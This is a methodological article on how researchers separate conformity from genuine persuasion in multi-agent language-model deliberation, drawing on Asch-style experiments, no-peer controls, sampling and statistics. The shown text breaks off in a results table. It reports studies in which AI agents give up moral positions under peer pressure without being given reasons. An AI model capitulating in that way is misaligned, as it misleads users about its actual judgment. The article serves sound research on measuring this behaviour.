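# Separating social pressure from argument when AI agents deliberate about values

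## What the experiments try to separate

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Chatbots run on such models, and so do language-model agents, which receive instructions and a record of events so far and reply with a message or a decision. In multi-agent deliberation, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers, and then answer again or vote. Researchers have had agents deliberate about moral and political questions as well as factual ones.

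An agent may change its answer after a discussion because a good argument persuaded it, because it followed the majority, or for reasons unrelated to the other agents. Researchers can rarely tell which from a transcript, so they compare discussions that differ in only one way. Their methods mostly go back to the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure in the 1950s.

### A promise and three objectors

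*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) illustrates its experiments with the question of whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others. On a scale from 1 to 7, an agent first answers 5, which leans towards "acceptable". Three other agents then argue for positions the experimenters assigned them. Suppose all three argue for 2, and the first agent, asked again, also answers 2.

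The focal agent is the agent under study, and the other three are scripted peers. The focal agent's baseline answer is 5. A flip is any departure from that baseline, whatever the cause, and an adoption is a flip to an answer that a peer gave. A move to 3 would have been a flip but not an adoption, because no peer gave that answer.

At least five things could have produced the 2:

- The software that runs a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the agent might have left 5 on a second run with no peers in sight.
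- Being asked again invites reconsideration, and the repeated question may itself hint that the first answer was wrong.
- Three answers of 2 may move the agent even if nobody explains them.
- The peers' identity may matter, for instance if the experimenter describes them as professional ethicists.
- The peers' reasons may matter. Perhaps one of them pointed out that a third person relies on the promise and would suffer if the agent broke it.

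Several of these can act in the same trial. Conformity covers the third and fourth. It is adoption above the rate that occurs without peers, caused by the peers' answers, number or identity rather than their reasons. An agent capitulates when it gives up its position under social pressure without receiving a reason that supports the change. It updates when it changes its position because of a relevant reason or real evidence.

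### How a language model arrives at a number

All the focal agent's information about its peers comes from the prompt, the text a model receives before it writes. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) includes one such prompt in full. In it, the model is in a meeting with 19 other people to choose a fruit to display in a room. The model privately prefers apple, but two people it consulted both said banana, and it must now vote. An experimenter can delete the two answers and run the prompt again to see how the model would have voted without them. A human subject would remember the first round, so the same person can't be retested this way.

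Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a single digit is normally one token. For each possible next token *i* the model computes a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, which the experimenter can often set. Near zero, the software almost always picks the highest-scoring token. At 1, it draws tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities, and higher values make those probabilities more even. If a model at temperature 1 assigns a probability of 70 percent to the answer 5 and 30 percent to the answer 3, two runs of the same prompt will give different answers 42 percent of the time. An experimenter has to measure this variation by running the prompt many times before attributing a flip to the peers.

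Some providers return the token probabilities along with the text. Wang and Koch rescaled the probabilities of the seven digits to add up to 1, which gave them the agent's whole distribution of answers. They could then detect a fall from 90 to 60 percent in the probability of the answer 5, which a single printed digit would probably not show because 5 is still the most likely answer. One of their eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not expose its probabilities, so they asked it each question 20 times at temperature 1 and counted the answers.

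### Asch's lines

Asch wanted to see what people do when everyone around them denies something they can plainly see. He set out the design in a 1951 chapter and gave the full procedure in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956). Seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and looked at two cards, one with a single line and one with three. Each student in turn called out which of the three matched the single line. Asch had instructed all but one of them beforehand. On 12 of the 18 trials, these confederates all named the same wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The one real subject nearly always sat next to last, so he heard almost everyone else before he spoke.

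Asch's confederates offered no arguments. He told them to announce their answers clearly and firmly but not to take issue with the subject. In work on AI agents, this is called a stance-only condition, in which the focal agent learns what its peers chose but not why.

Another 37 students judged the same lines without knowing anyone else's answers, and they erred on 0.7 percent of the critical judgments. The 123 subjects who faced a majority erred on 36.8 percent. About a quarter of them never gave way to the majority, while 27 percent erred on eight or more of the 12 critical trials. On the six trials where the majority answered correctly, the 123 subjects made only three errors in 738 judgments. Because students rarely erred without a wrong majority, Asch could attribute practically every error to the majority's influence.

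The control students, though, wrote their answers on a form, while the subjects in the main experiment spoke theirs aloud in front of a group. The two conditions therefore differed in whether answers were public as well as in whether subjects faced a majority. This hardly matters for lines that people match correctly 99 times in 100, but on a question where people waver, speaking aloud might shift answers by itself.

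Asch also varied the majority's size and unanimity, and reported the results in his 1955 article *Opinions and Social Pressure*. Against a single opponent, subjects answered correctly on nearly all trials. They erred on 13.6 percent of trials against two opponents and 31.8 percent against three. Larger groups, up to 15, added little. One ally who answered truthfully cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. Errors also dropped, to 9 percent, when one confederate broke with the majority by choosing a line still further from the truth. Much of the majority's force therefore came from its unanimity.

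These effects have lasted. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, recruited 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33 percent with five confederates. Paying subjects for correct answers lowered it to 25 percent.

The subjects who gave way in Asch's experiments called out the same wrong number for different reasons. In interviews afterwards, some said they had concluded that they were wrong and the majority was right. Some had not wanted to spoil his results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves and tried to hide it.

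### Fitting in and finding out

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, sorted such motives into two kinds. Normative influence is pressure "to conform with the positive expectations of another". The subject agrees in order to gain acceptance or avoid friction. Under informational influence, the subject takes other people's answers as evidence about reality. To show that informational influence needs no social motive, they imagined someone judging two lines in an optical illusion and then learning that a trusted measuring instrument gives a different answer. The instrument would sway most people, even though hardly anyone has a social motive for agreeing with an instrument.

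They then reran Asch's task with 101 students at New York University. Each student faced a wrong majority of three on 24 trials. In the face-to-face version, students made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. In a second version, partitions hid the students from one another and they answered by pressing buttons. A concealed assistant controlled the lights that supposedly showed the others' answers. Average errors fell to 5.92. A third version kept the partitions and buttons but made each group a team, and the five teams out of twenty with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. Average errors rose to 12.47, even though the prize rewarded accuracy. Seven of the fifteen students in this version mentioned, without prompting, an obligation to the others.

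Deutsch and Gerard attributed the differences between versions to normative influence. The students behind partitions still made more errors than people judging alone, which they attributed largely to informational influence. The division is rough. Deutsch and Gerard reported that many of the students behind partitions had not realised that nobody could identify their answers, so the 5.92 errors probably reflect some wish to fit in. The prize could also have made the others' answers look more careful, and so better evidence. Deutsch and Gerard assumed it did not, because in both versions the others were visibly trying to answer correctly and were able to do so.

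In another variation, which bears directly on the promise trial, students wrote down their own answer before learning anyone else's, and they made far fewer errors. Face to face, they averaged 1.67 errors if they kept the sheet and 2.52 if they signed it and handed it in. Most experiments on language models begin by asking the focal agent for a baseline answer. If that answer stays in the prompt, asking for it may commit the agent in the same way and make it less likely to change its answer.

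### Asch's method with moral questions

Psychologists have since replaced the lines with moral dilemmas. Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023), in *Online Moral Conformity*, ran the experiment over video calls with 120 adults. Half of the key dilemmas involved direct personal harm. In the experimental condition, four confederates answered first and all took the side that most people had rejected in earlier research. In the control condition, participants answered alone. One dilemma was whether a doctor may kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Nobody in the control condition approved, but 15 percent did after hearing four people approve. Another dilemma concerned breaking the arm of a terrorist's son to stop a bomb. Approval was 78 percent in the control condition and 62 percent when the confederates said no.

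Answers moved in the confederates' direction on all eight dilemmas, and the difference was statistically significant on four. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues report that Kundu and Cummins had earlier found conformity when participants answered dilemmas aloud among confederates. *Conformorality. A Study on Group Conditioning of Normative Judgment* (Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova, 2012) had also found it, especially when participants strongly felt other people's presence. In that study, the effect disappeared when participants only read the confederates' answers on a screen and typed their own. This suggests that agents that exchange only text might not conform, but several other studies changed people's moral judgments with written statistics about what a group preferred.

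Children show something like Deutsch and Gerard's two layers. In *The influence of observers on children's conformity in moral judgment behavior*, children rated kind acts less favourably after three adults had called the acts "not okay", even when the adults sat elsewhere and could not witness the rating. The effect was larger when observers were present, and larger still when they could hear the child's opinion.

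A changed moral judgment is still harder to interpret than a wrong answer about the length of a line. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues compared two groups of people and did not ask anyone for a judgment before the confederates spoke, so they can show that answers shifted but not which participants changed theirs. Asch did not need individual baselines because practically everyone sees the right line. With opinions, some people would agree even without pressure. Franzen and Mader cite an early experiment by the psychologist Richard Crutchfield in which 58 percent of subjects under group pressure agreed that a threatened society may suspend free speech, compared with 19 percent of those who answered alone. Counting every agreement as conformity would have overstated the group's effect by about half.

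Moral judgments also change without any group. *Moral conformity in a digital world*, a study of how people judge others' character, had no control group and acknowledges that some judgments could have changed naturally over time. It cites research in which people's moral judgments six to eight days apart correlated at around 0.6 to 0.7. That is generally stable, as the paper says, but it leaves room for a fair number of judgments to flip without anyone's influence.

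Social pressure is even harder to separate from argument when the group gives reasons. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* describes an early study of attitudes to divorce in which Kenneth Hardy had his confederates explain their opinions as well as state them. This is closer to a real discussion than Asch's classroom experiment was. But a subject who changes sides after hearing six people disagree and give reasons may be responding to the reasons or to the fact that six people disagree.

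### No answer key

No instrument can settle the promise question the way a ruler settles which line is longer. Wang and Koch chose moral dilemmas partly for that reason. People can defend either option by appealing to different values, so an answer reflects the priorities of whoever gives it. But it also means the usual way of scoring no longer works. Suppose the focal agent moves from 5 to 2. The recorded numbers are the same whether a peer raised a consideration that the agent had missed or the peers only repeated "2". The first case is an improvement, or at least a respectable change of view, and the second is capitulation.

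Standing firm is just as hard to score. An agent that stays at 5 may have weighed the objection and found it weak, or it might have stayed at 5 however good the objection was. A test that counts every flip as a failure would give the highest score to a model that never changes its answer, even when it should.

It is also less clear what counts as informational influence here. When several people with working eyes agree about the length of a line, their agreement is good evidence, but it is disputable whether three peers who agree about a promise give evidence about what is right. In Wang and Koch's study, their agreement is very weak evidence because the peers are copies of the same model as the focal agent and argue for positions they did not choose. However, the focal agent may be unable to tell this from its prompt, so treating them as three independent judges may be a reasonable mistake.

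Bito and colleagues argue that where a correct answer exists, peers' opinions serve as information for reaching it, and a wish to fit in is hard to observe. They therefore used a vote on apples and bananas, which has no correct answer. But a preference about fruit differs from a moral judgment. When a group is choosing something for a shared room, what the others want is a good reason to vote for it, whereas three people's dislike of promise-breaking is not, in the same way, a reason to think it wrong. A switch to banana could therefore be simple consideration rather than a wish to fit in.

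Results from factual questions may not carry over to moral ones. Wang and Koch found that on moral dilemmas, models moved readily towards a view close to their own but much less towards a distant one. When they repeated the test with 17 factual items, three of the four models showed no significant effect of distance, and one, Qwen-3.7-Max, did not move towards the suggested answer at all. They conclude that the pattern is specific to moral judgment, but the difference might instead reflect the models' confidence. They kept only factual items on which a model already put at least 70 percent of its probability on the correct side, and they did not filter the moral dilemmas this way.

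## Repeated sampling and the condition without peers

In the promise trial, the focal agent answers 5, reads three arguments for 2, and then answers 2. To find out what the peers contributed, an experimenter first has to estimate how often the agent would have answered 2 without them. Researchers do this by running the same prompt many times, reading the model's token probabilities, or asking the agent again without peers. These methods can give quite different baselines for the same agent.

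### Three ways to measure a baseline

The simplest method is to send the original prompt many times, each time in a new session, and count the answers. If 50 runs give the answer 5 in forty runs, 3 in eight and 2 in two, the baseline is that whole distribution rather than only the first answer. A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate. Wang and Koch took 20 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way when the true share is 50 percent. The small sample mattered little in their case because Sonnet gave its most common rating 98 percent of the time on average.

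Reading token probabilities takes a single call instead of many repeated samples. Some providers return only the five most likely tokens, so Wang and Koch treated the missing digits as having almost no probability, after checking that the returned tokens covered more than 99 percent of the probability on digits. A bigger limitation is that the method measures the answer an agent would give immediately, while many agents write out their reasoning first. Their reasoning can lead to different answers in different runs, and the probability of the final token depends on the reasoning before it. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, recorded these probabilities for agents that reasoned before answering. Agents that later changed their answer when they reconsidered it alone had given the original an average probability of 84 percent, compared with 89 percent for agents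 that never changed their answer. A high probability after reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the agent would give the same answer again.

Neither method covers what happens when an agent that has already answered is asked again, as it is in a discussion. The no-peer control reproduces this by having the agent answer the same number of times without ever seeing a peer.

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) measured the effect of the second request without random variation. Hu and Qu tested six small models on factual and reasoning questions and always took the option with the highest probability, so every flip came from the changed prompt. They used two kinds of prompt, neither of which suggested an answer. A request to double-check turned 10.3 percent of correct answers into wrong ones, and six neutral reminder lines, such as an instruction to review the question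 carefully, did so for 19.7 percent.

Hao and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to wording on 198 difficult science questions. When they showed the agent its earlier answer and asked it to answer "again", 8.8 percent of answers changed. When they asked it to "reconsider", 16.7 percent changed. They also sent the original question three times in separate calls, without showing any earlier answer, and 22.4 percent of the pairs of responses to the same question disagreed. The agent was thus steadier when it could see its earlier answer, much as Deutsch and Gerard's students were steadier after writing their judgments down. Separate calls would therefore overstate how often such an agent changes its answer in a discussion that displays its earlier one. A control that uses the word "again" would set the baseline too low for a peer condition that uses "reconsider". The safest control keeps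 the exact wording of the peer condition and removes only the peers.

All these re-asking rates come from questions with correct answers. For moral questions, Wang and Koch included trials that reminded the agent of its earlier rating and gave no argument. They also wrote two alternative wordings of the scenario for about a fifth of their dilemmas. Depending on the model and variant, the most likely rating stayed the same across all three wordings in only 50 to 75 percent of these dilemmas, although the models ranked the dilemmas in much the same order each time. The effect of a small difference in wording between the control and the peer condition could easily be mistaken for persuasion.

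### One starting answer, three conditions

Hao and colleagues built their main experiment around the no-peer control. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions without any contact. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, and 1,040 of these had complete records, which gave 5,200 combinations of an agent and a question. From each agent's first answer, the researchers then started three separate calls:

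- In the self-reflection condition, the agent saw its own earlier answer and reconsidered.
- In the stance-only condition, it also saw the other four agents' answers.
- In the full-reasoning condition, it saw the others' answers and their reasoning.

The calls ran in parallel, so nothing the agent read in one condition could influence it in another. Hao and colleagues sorted the 5,200 pairs by how the agent behaved across all three conditions.

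| What the agent did | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped when it reconsidered alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Held alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing stances | 960 | 18.5% |
| Held alone and after stances, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Kept its answer in all three conditions | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Showed some other pattern | 143 | 2.8% |

With no peer information, 36.98 percent of the pairs flipped. Of the 3,277 that held steady alone, 29.30 percent adopted a peer's answer after seeing stances. Without the control, an experimenter might have attributed all 2,436 flips in the stance-only condition to the peers, although in 1,342 of those cases the same agent had also flipped alone.

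The 37 percent comes from questions on which copies of one model had already disagreed, so it is not a general rate of instability. On the science questions, the flip rate under self-reflection was 39 percent for the 105 questions with disagreement. When Hao and colleagues made the same request to reconsider on all 198 questions, the rate was 16.7 percent.

Using copies of one model creates a subtler problem. An agent that gave an unusual answer by chance will often give the common one on a second try, even without seeing its peers' answers. Because most of its peers gave the common answer too, the change looks exactly like following the majority.

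Other models behaved very differently. When reconsidering alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash flipped in 11.91 percent of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 74.07 percent. Qwen3-Plus flipped less often, in 47.83 percent of cases, when it could see its peers' stances. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers may have steadied a model that is very unstable when asked to reconsider. Subtracting the rate alone from the rate with peers would put the peers' effect at about minus 26 percentage points, even though some agents did adopt a peer's answer.

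The control also changes the conclusion about whether discussion helps. On the questions with disagreement, the share of correct answers rose from 36.88 percent to 42.17 percent after self-reflection alone. Over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35 percent of the time after self-reflection and exactly as often after full reasoning, which used 57 percent more tokens. Someone who compared only the answers before and after discussion would have credited the peers with a gain the agents could make alone. An agent considering a moral question might likewise notice an overlooked consideration simply because it takes a second look.

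### Why one control run is not enough

Hao and colleagues call the 960 adoptions after stances "strict conformity", which is too strong because each agent had to pass only one control run. Suppose an agent gives answer A with probability 0.8 in every condition, so its peers have no effect on it. If it answers A at the start and again when it reconsiders alone, it counts as stable. When it then answers with its peers' stances in view, it still has a 20 percent chance of giving a different answer. If that answer matches a peer's, the experimenter wrongly records conformity.

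Requiring more control runs would exclude many unstable agents. An agent that gives A with probability 0.8 does so in all ten runs only 11 percent of the time, while one with probability 0.99 does so 90 percent of the time. But it is simpler to run both conditions repeatedly and compare the rates. The agent with probability 0.8 would fail to give A in about 20 percent of runs both with and without peers, so the difference would correctly be near zero.

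Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a single control run can also miss real influence. An agent that happens to flip alone is left out of the count, even if the peers' stances would have moved it.

A second solo run would give a good estimate of how much of the 29.30 percent is due to chance. The amount to subtract is the share of "stable" agents that moved, in that run, to an answer their unseen peers had given. The pairs surely differ in how likely they are to flip, and those that passed the control are probably steadier than average, but one run isn't enough to measure how much steadier. If all 5,200 pairs had the same 37 percent probability of flipping, chance could account for the entire figure. It is very unlikely to do so, though. In 500 other cases, picked from questions where GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, agents chose a particular wrong answer 8.2 percent of the time without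 having seen it and 63.6 percent of the time after one peer gave it.

### Controls for longer discussions

Each extra round gives an agent another chance to change its answer, so a discussion with several rounds needs a control that also has several. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran three-agent discussions on 2,400 questions, 800 of them about values and moral judgment. In their matched reflection control, each agent answered the same questions over the same number of rounds and received the same messages with the other agents' responses removed. They tested three small models with publicly available weights.

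On 600 of the questions, the discussions lasted twelve rounds. Among groups that disagreed at the start, between 94 and 99 percent ended up unanimous, depending on the model. About 36 percent of the groups in the reflection control also became unanimous, although their members exchanged no messages. Copies of one model often settle on the same answer without discussion, so measuring final agreement without a control would overstate the effect of discussion.

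The control also matters for assessing stability. For Llama-3.1-8B, 70 percent of discussion groups made no further changes after the first round of exchange, compared with 14 percent of groups in the reflection control. Like Qwen3-Plus, this model changed its answers more without peers.

Discussion had a large effect on questions about values. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, unanimity was 37 points higher with discussion than with reflection on moral trade-offs, such as whether a school should group pupils by ability if this raises average results but widens the gap between pupils. It was 34 points higher on public policy, and about the same in both conditions on clear moral norms, where the agents agreed anyway. These differences can't yet be attributed to conformity, because the agents read one another's reasons as well as their answers. Separating the effect of the reasons from that of the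 answers requires a stance-only condition, in which agents see only their peers' answers, like the one Hao and colleagues used.

### A hundred runs per condition

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) avoid relying on a single control run by asking the same question a hundred times in each condition. They asked six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to choose a word for the blank in each of ten sentences, which is a matter of neither fact nor values.

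Each model first filled in the blank freely 100 times, which showed the words it tends to use. The researchers then built multiple-choice questions, each with a pair of words and two fillers that also made sense in the blank but were far in meaning from the model's most frequent word. In the alone phase, the model answered each question 100 times, each time in a new session. In the group phase, the prompt also listed answers from one to ten invented participants, who had all chosen the word of the pair that the model had picked less often alone. The model answered 100 times for each group size.

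Every phase used the same 100 random orderings of the four options. This matters because many models favour certain positions or letters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which one model chose option A 34.6 percent of the time and option D 15.8 percent, although the correct answers were evenly spread. If the planted word had appeared as option A more often in the group phase, the model might have chosen it more often for that reason alone.

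The measure of influence is a difference in shares:

Δ = *k*₁/*N*₁ − *k*₀/*N*₀

Here *k*₀ is the number of times the model chose the planted word when answering alone, out of *N*₀ valid answers, and *k*₁ and *N*₁ are the same counts with participants present. In a sentence about bookshelf instructions, GPT-6 Sol chose "confusing" over "complicated" in 39 percent of runs when alone and 86 percent after one participant had chosen it, so Δ is 47 points.

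Rajasekaran and Vasileiou used Fisher's exact test to check whether such a difference could be due to chance. The test's p-value is the probability that randomly dividing all 200 answers into two groups of 100 would produce a split at least as lopsided as the real one. They ran at least 24 such tests for each model and sentence. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 24 tests of effects that don't exist would yield about one false positive on average, so they applied Holm's correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next smallest with 0.05/23, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

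Their results give a rough idea of how large a change 100 runs can detect. A rise from 0 to 10 percent passed the corrected test for GPT-6 Sol, but a rise from 50 to 69 percent did not for GPT-6 Luna. Shares near 50 percent vary more between batches of runs, so a change there must be larger to be detected.

With a single participant, the planted word's share rose by an average of 22 points when the word was another of the model's own frequent choices. The share barely changed when the word was far in meaning from the model's favourite. This resembles Wang and Koch's finding about distance on moral dilemmas.

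The design slightly inflates Δ because it uses the same runs from the alone phase to pick the less popular word and to measure that word's baseline. If a model is truly split 50–50 between two words, the less popular word in a batch of 100 runs will have an average share of about 46 percent, but its share in a new batch will average 50 percent even without peers. This four-point difference is small next to the reported effects, but it would matter in a study of small effects. An experimenter can avoid it by choosing the planted answer from one batch of solo runs and measuring the baseline in another.

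### Changes across the whole scale

Δ tracks only the answer that the peers gave. On a seven-point moral scale, peers who argue for 2 might move the agent from 5 to 4, and Δ would miss this completely. Total variation distance compares the whole distributions:

TVD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*o*) − *q*(*o*)|

The sum runs over all possible answers *o*, where *p* is the distribution without peers and *q* is the distribution with them. Suppose the agent alone gives 5 in 60 percent of runs, 4 in 30 percent and 2 in 10 percent. With peers arguing for 2, it gives 5 in 30 percent, 4 in 60 percent and 2 in 10 percent. The share of 2 hasn't changed, so Δ is zero, but the total variation distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.3, because 30 percent of the probability has moved from 5 to 4.

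Rajasekaran and Vasileiou calculated both measures, which differed by more than 0.02 in only 20 of 1,584 comparisons. Nearly all the movement in their experiment went to or from the planted word. That is less likely on a rating scale, where an agent can compromise.

Total variation distance can't be negative, so random variation alone usually makes it greater than zero. Two batches of 100 runs from an agent that gives each of two answers half the time will be about 0.06 apart on average. To account for this, an experimenter can shuffle the labels "alone" and "with peers" among the runs thousands of times and see how large the distance gets by chance. Total variation distance also ignores how far an answer moves, so a shift from 5 to 4 counts the same as a shift from 5 to 1. For a rating scale, it makes sense to also report the change in the average rating, as Wang and Koch did.

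### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent in the promise trial answers 2 in 20 percent of runs when it reconsiders alone, and the experimenter wants to be able to detect a rise to 35 percent when three peers have answered 2. The usual targets are a significance threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80 percent, meaning that the test detects a real rise of this size four times out of five. The standard approximation for the number of runs in each condition is

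*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.20, *p*₂ is 0.35 and *p̄* is their average, 0.275. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the threshold and the power. The square roots come to about 0.631 and 0.622, the bracket to 1.76, and *n* to about 138. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculation of this kind.

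The number of runs required depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a rise from 20 to 25 percent would take about 1,100 runs per condition. For the original example, a rise from 20 to 35 percent, Fisher's exact test is somewhat more conservative than the approximation and would need around 150. If the result also had to pass the strictest step of a Holm correction over 24 tests, the approximation gives about 270. With 100 runs per condition and no correction, an experimenter would detect that rise about two times in three, so a non-significant result in such a study is poor evidence that the peers had no effect.

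### Runs are not questions

The 138 runs would show whether peers influence this agent's answers to this question as worded. Because all of them concern a single promise, neither they nor more runs of the same prompt would show whether peers influence its answers to moral questions in general.

Mixing up the two can make results look far more certain than they are. Didenko and colleagues gave models 225 short scenarios about cultural values, such as conflicts between obedience and autonomy, and ran most models 30 times on each, for 6,750 answers per model. But at the temperature of 0 they used, the runs of a scenario were nearly identical, so 30 of them carried little more information than one. Treating all 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Didenko and colleagues instead averaged the runs of each scenario and used the 225 averages.

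Usually the runs of one question are similar without being identical. The design effect measures how much information the repetition costs:

DEFF = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of runs per question and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation. *ρ* is 0 if runs of the same question are no more alike than runs of different questions, and 1 if runs of the same question are always identical. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 on programming tasks. If moral dilemmas behaved similarly, 50 runs on each of 20 dilemmas would produce 1,000 answers, equivalent to 21 to 33 independent ones.

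More runs also bring diminishing returns. Let *B* be the variance of the peers' effect between questions and *W* the variance that comes from random differences between runs. With *Q* questions and *R* runs of each, the variance of the average effect is

*B*/*Q* + *W*/(*QR*)

Extra runs shrink only the second term. Once that is small, the experimenter should spend the remaining budget on new dilemmas.

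Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors that account for such clusters of related answers. Another common solution is the cluster bootstrap, which draws questions at random with replacement, keeps every run of each question drawn, and recalculates the effect. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of results form a confidence interval. Hao and colleagues used this method for their 29.30 percent and obtained an interval from 27.5 to 31.2.

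The right choice of cluster isn't always obvious. Batra and colleagues resampled questions, but their 220 moral trade-offs come from 51 basic scenarios, varied by changes such as larger numbers or public scrutiny. They advise keeping the variants of a scenario together when resampling. If an agent treats all variants of a scenario alike, intervals based on 220 separate questions would be about half as wide as they should be. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou treated each combination of a model and a sentence as a cluster, which gives 60 clusters but still only ten sentences. Their averages are better evidence about those ten sentences than about word choice in general.

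### What temperature and seeds control

Some experimenters set the temperature to 0, hoping to remove randomness. Hao and colleagues did so in their main experiment, but 22.4 percent of pairs of identical calls still disagreed. On the science questions, raising the temperature to 1 increased the flip rate under self-reflection only from 39 to 47 percent, so most of the instability was already present at temperature 0.

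The main reason is that a provider's server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch slightly alters the rounding in the calculations. A tiny difference can change which token is most probable, and all the text after it may then differ. Didenko and colleagues describe a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. With software that made the calculations independent of the batch, all 1,000 runs produced the same text.

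According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these numerical differences barely change token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. They are therefore especially likely to affect a model's answers to moral questions on which it is undecided.

Even a perfectly repeatable temperature of 0 would distort the measurement. Suppose an agent answers immediately, with a 55 percent probability of answering 5 and a 45 percent probability of answering 2. At temperature 0 it always answers 5. If the peers shift the probabilities by ten points, it always answers 2, so a small change looks like a complete reversal. If another agent's probability of answering 5 falls from 95 to 55 percent, its answer stays the same. Sampling at temperature 1 would show both changes at their true size. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports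 that users can't set the temperature of GPT-5. For such models, the experimenter has to measure the variation at whatever setting the provider uses.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou used a fixed seed, the number that starts a random number generator, for the order of the options and their other random draws. The same seed produces the same sequence of numbers, so someone else can recreate their prompts exactly. The seed does not control the sampling inside the companies' models, so a repetition with the same seed would still give somewhat different counts.

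Researchers who run a model on their own computers can fix the seed for its word choices too. That makes a run repeatable if the hardware and batches stay the same, but the result is still one draw from the agent's distribution. Using the same seed with and without peers doesn't remove chance from the comparison either. The prompts differ, so the same random numbers can select different words, and the two texts diverge after the first different word.

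## How many peers disagree and in what order they speak

In the promise trial, a no-peer control can show that the three peers caused the focal agent's move from 5 to 2, but not whether one peer would have been enough. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the number of opponents, which can easily also change whether the agent still has an ally, how many arguments it reads, and who speaks last.

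### Adding opponents and replacing allies

An experimenter can raise the number of opponents by adding new ones, as Asch did when he tested group size with subjects who had no ally, or by keeping the group the same size and turning allies into opponents one by one. The second method keeps the prompt about equally long, but each step removes a supporter as well as adding an opponent, so it measures the effect of the majority's share of the group rather than its size.

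Rajasekaran and Vasileiou increased the number of invented opponents in their word-choice task, which involves neither facts nor values. When the planted word was one the model often chose on its own, its share of the model's choices rose by an average of 22 percentage points with one opponent and 49 points with ten. Between five and ten opponents, the average rise changed by less than 3 points, and for GPT-6 Sol the rise was smaller with ten than with five. In Asch's classroom experiments, the effect levelled off at three opponents.

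When ten participants chose a word the model had never written by itself, that word gained 30 points if it was close in meaning to the model's favourite word. Words far in meaning gained nothing, however many participants chose them, whereas Asch's subjects often named a plainly wrong line. The distant words may have gained nothing partly because they started with a very low probability. GPT-6 Sol's rise from 39 to 86 percent in the bookshelf sentence multiplies the odds of the planted word by almost ten. The same multiplication would raise a word from 0.01 percent to only about 0.1 percent, which would probably not show up in a hundred runs.

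A list of ten participants also repeats the planted word ten times, and language models tend to repeat words that are already in the prompt. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, avoided this by reporting the peers' answers as percentages. They asked yes-or-no questions, many of them about values or policy, on green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI. The prompt included the model's supposed earlier answer and the share of its ten peers who had given the same or the opposite answer. Only these shares changed between conditions, in steps of ten percentage points, with 30 runs at each step.

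The flip rate followed an S-shaped curve as more peers disagreed, rising steeply around a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Flash flipped only when more than 70 percent of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini flipped when only a minority did. Both models date from 2024. The thresholds probably also depend on the wording of the prompt, which told the models to take their peers' responses into account.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that models that had supposedly said yes to a question about values resisted disagreement, while models that had supposedly said no switched easily. They call this a persuasion asymmetry, but it is hard to interpret because they did not measure baseline answers. The models that switched may have been returning to the answer they would have given on their own. The pattern was reversed on questions about feelings, perhaps because models tend to deny having feelings.

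### Three peers and a moral dilemma

In their third study, Wang and Koch instead replaced allies with opponents. As in the promise trial, the focal agent rated a dilemma, read three scripted peers' arguments, and rated it again. Supporters took a position on the agent's side of the scale's midpoint, and opponents took one on the other side. The ratio of supporters to opponents was 3:0, 2:1, 1:2 or 0:3.

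The table gives the share of trials in which the agent's initial rating had a probability below one half after the discussion. Wang and Koch call this the conformity rate. It is broader than conformity as defined at the start, because it includes moves to a rating that no peer gave and moves caused by a good argument.

| Model | 3:0 | 2:1 | 1:2 | 0:3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 10.1% | 2.9% | 43.2% |
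| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.4% | 8.7% | 8.6% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | 60.2% |
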